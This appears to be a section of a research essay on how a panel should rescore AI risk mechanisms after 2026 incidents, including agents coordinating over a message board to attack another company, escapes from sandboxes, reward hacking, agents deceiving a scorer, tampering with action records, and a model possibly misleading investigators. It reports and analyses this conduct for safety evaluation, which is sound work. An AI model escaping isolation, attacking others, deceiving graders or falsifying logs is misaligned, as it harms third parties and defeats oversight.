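The score for **coordination** changes the most. It was previously based on the assumption that messages between agents caused about 2% of unauthorised actions. In the July attack, one agent found working passwords and shared them, and more than 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board soon joined in. If at least half of the agents that joined would not have attacked Hugging Face on their own, coordination caused more than 50% of the unauthorised actions, and its importance in testing is high. Its importance in training rises to medium because OpenAI found that agents had been leaving each other notes during training since May, and that these notes helped some of them reach the internet.

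The score for internal use stays low because the scenario assumes that most tasks involve a single agent. A company that uses teams of agents should probably score it higher. Anthropic has found that teams of agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents do. Knowledge stays poor because nobody has compared the same tasks with and without a message board.

**Reward hacking** keeps its importance scores, but its knowledge score falls. The 2025 studies would not have led a panel to expect hundreds of agents to attack another company. The rate of reward hacking also changed a hundredfold between two set-ups, far more than the factor of ten that "partial" knowledge allows. A developer that always used the same set-up and measured the rate there could justify a higher score.

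**Faulty isolation** needs two rows because the two companies' environments failed in different ways. Anthropic's models went through an opening that someone had left by mistake, while OpenAI's agents exploited a flaw that nobody knew about. The simple check proposed for the original table was to run an ordinary program in randomly chosen environments and see whether it can reach the internet. That would probably have found the first problem but not the second. To find the second, the developer would need to have a capable agent try to break out of a sealed copy of the environment.

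The knowledge score for openings left by mistake rises to "partial" because Anthropic's review includes the total number of runs. Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000. If the incidents were independent, the 95% range is roughly one in 16,000 to one in 230,000, which is within a factor of ten of the estimate. This rate applies to Anthropic's own tests at the time, and it counts break-ins, so it doesn't measure how many environments were open.

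**Misunderstanding** becomes highly important in testing because false beliefs about the environment contributed to all three of Anthropic's incidents. Anthropic thinks its models probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly stated which systems were out of bounds. But OpenAI's agents knew that their attack was out of scope. When the two companies' incidents suggest different scores, the table uses the higher one, as it does when phases differ. Someone else might count Anthropic's incidents under **evaluation awareness**, because the models treated real systems as part of a test. That would raise the importance of evaluation awareness in testing to high and put it in first place too.

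The evidence about **misleading written reasoning** is mixed. OpenAI's agents wrote openly about their plans to deceive the scorer, which is encouraging for anyone who relies on reading their reasoning. But Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. The knowledge score falls mainly because the best measurements come from older models, and a good study of Astra could raise it again.

**Tampering with records** is new. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, an agent had made the record of an action differ from what it did. Every case they found was a small trial, so the importance score is low for now. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read. It's unclear how this fits with the altered entries in transcripts OpenAI supplied, unless they read a different record. A panel should ask about this before relying on either statement.

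Some of the September news about Astra doesn't change any score. OpenAI reports stricter isolation, monitoring of everything the model does, and an alignment evaluation that can block internal use. These could reduce unauthorised actions, but a score should fall only when someone has measured how many attempts they stop. OpenAI also reports that Astra is much better than Sol at resisting "jailbreaks", in which people trick a model into ignoring its safety training. That improvement concerns misuse, which none of these rows covers.

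### How much should one incident count?

Incidents are selected evidence, because people hear about the test that led to a break-in and seldom about the thousands in which nothing happened. Suppose ten developers run risky tests, and a panel wants to know whether serious escapes are common (each developer has a 50% chance of one this year) or rare (a 5% chance). If the panel picked one developer at random and found an escape, the odds that escapes are common would rise tenfold. But if the panel only heard that some developer had had an escape, the odds would rise by a factor of about 2.5, because at least one of the ten would have an escape 99.9% of the time if escapes were common and 40% of the time if they were rare.

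A lack of reported break-ins is also weak evidence that none happened. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations its models had broken into, and neither had noticed. Reviewing all runs, as Anthropic did, avoids much of this problem. Its review found 0.04 break-ins per 1,000 runs. In OpenAI's test, about 700 agents attacked out of perhaps 20,000 to 100,000, which would be 7 to 35 per 1,000, at least 160 times Anthropic's rate. But people are discussing OpenAI's test because it went wrong, so its rate is weak evidence about OpenAI's other tests.

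Studies can also overlap. The two August reports describe the same incident, and OpenAI drew on the outside investigation for its own. The outside investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, although Sol was one of the models involved in the attack. They caught it making errors and couldn't rule out that it had misled them. A panel should treat the two reports as little more than one study. The 700 attackers weren't independent either, because they read the same messages and mostly ran on the same model, so a beta calculation of how often a large test goes badly wrong should count the whole attack as one failure.

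A *null result*, where a study finds no effect, should lower an importance score less if the study was unlikely to detect the effect. Suppose a panel thinks there is a 50% chance that a mechanism matters. If a study that would detect it 80% of the time finds nothing, the chance falls to 17%. If the study would detect it only 10% of the time, the chance falls to 47%. A null result from a test of coordination with five agents that each run for an hour would also be weak evidence, because the message board grew out of thousands of agents running for days. Wijk and colleagues looked for subtle tampering and found none, but this is also a weak null result because such tampering would be hard to find.

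### When to rescore

It helps if a panel decides before a study how each result would change the score. For coordination, the developer could run the same tasks with and without a shared message board. The panel might agree to raise the importance score to high if removing the board cuts unauthorised actions by more than half, and to keep it low if removing the board cuts them by less than 10% in a study large enough to detect a bigger effect. Without such an agreement, people who liked the old score can always find a reason to dismiss the result. Writing down the reasoning behind the old score also guards against hindsight bias. In 2025 there was little direct evidence that coordination was an obvious danger, though after July it is easy to believe that it always was.

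A panel also needs triggers for a review, as the months before the attack show. On 26 May, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a test in which agents were using the software store as a message board, but the staff on call advised that nobody needed to stop it. On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked the store offline. OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found and resumed testing on 7 July, and the next day agents began to build a new message board. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response had not yet grasped how significant the messages were.

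If any unplanned communication between agents triggered a review of the coordination score, a review would have been due on 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack. Other sensible triggers are a new model version, a new safeguard, a model reaching a higher danger level in the developer's own policy, and a result well outside the range the panel predicted. These rules work only if someone records these events. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth.

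Revising scores too often can mistake noise for change and keep researchers from finishing work. Suppose an agent's true failure rate is steady at 10%, and a panel rescores the problem every month using only that month's 20 trials. The panel will see no failures in 12% of months and four or more in another 13%. In about a quarter of months, the problem will seem to have vanished or at least doubled, even though the true rate is the same. If the top priority changes every three months and a research team needs two months to switch topics, a team that follows the top priority will spend two-thirds of its time switching.

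A panel can avoid most of this by adding up its evidence over time and changing a grade only when the estimate is clearly past the boundary. It can also wait for a proper investigation. Wijk and colleagues had about 285 transcripts for their first two visits and received about 1,200 for the third, and they revised their report substantially after each return visit. A panel that had rescored every row after the first visit would have had to redo much of the work. Precautions that take little effort shouldn't wait for a new score, though. Anthropic, for example, stopped all its hacking tests on the day it began its review.

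### When an answer becomes cheaper

New evidence can also change how much effort it takes to answer a question. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI agents working as researchers had found fixes for all ten alignment failures it gave them, without making the models less capable. The failures included deception and telling users what they want to hear. The agents proposed ways of retraining a model, tested them and tried again. On deception, they closed 85% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, compared with 20% for human researchers. According to Anthropic's paper, the best method also worked in a separate test of longer conversations and on a model 4.5 times as large.

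Jengar (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task*, reports that AI researchers in an earlier Anthropic study spent $18,000 over 800 hours (about $22 an hour) on a problem in which a weaker model supervises the training of a stronger one. They closed 97% of the performance gap, compared with 23% for people.

Making a study cheaper doesn't change the importance of the mechanism it examines or how well anyone understands it, but it can change what a funder should do next. If an answer is worth $50,000 to a developer and the study costs $80,000, the developer shouldn't fund it. If the cost falls to $20,000, the study is worth doing. However, if a cheap fix such as retraining reliably stops a behaviour, the behaviour becomes less important and explaining it becomes less urgent, even if nobody knows why it occurred.

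Anthropic was testing its own product, on problems where a benchmark could score each attempt automatically. Many questions in the table have no such score. Wijk and colleagues spent about $400,000 of computing credits in six days when they used AI agents to work out what had happened at OpenAI. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages, often missed the most important findings and made errors that took the investigators some time to notice. Even so, people alone could not have done the work in that time. For now, the price has probably fallen most for questions where a program can check the answer, such as whether an agent can break out of a sealed environment. Questions such as whether an agent misunderstood its instructions still need a person to read the evidence and decide, so their price has probably fallen less.
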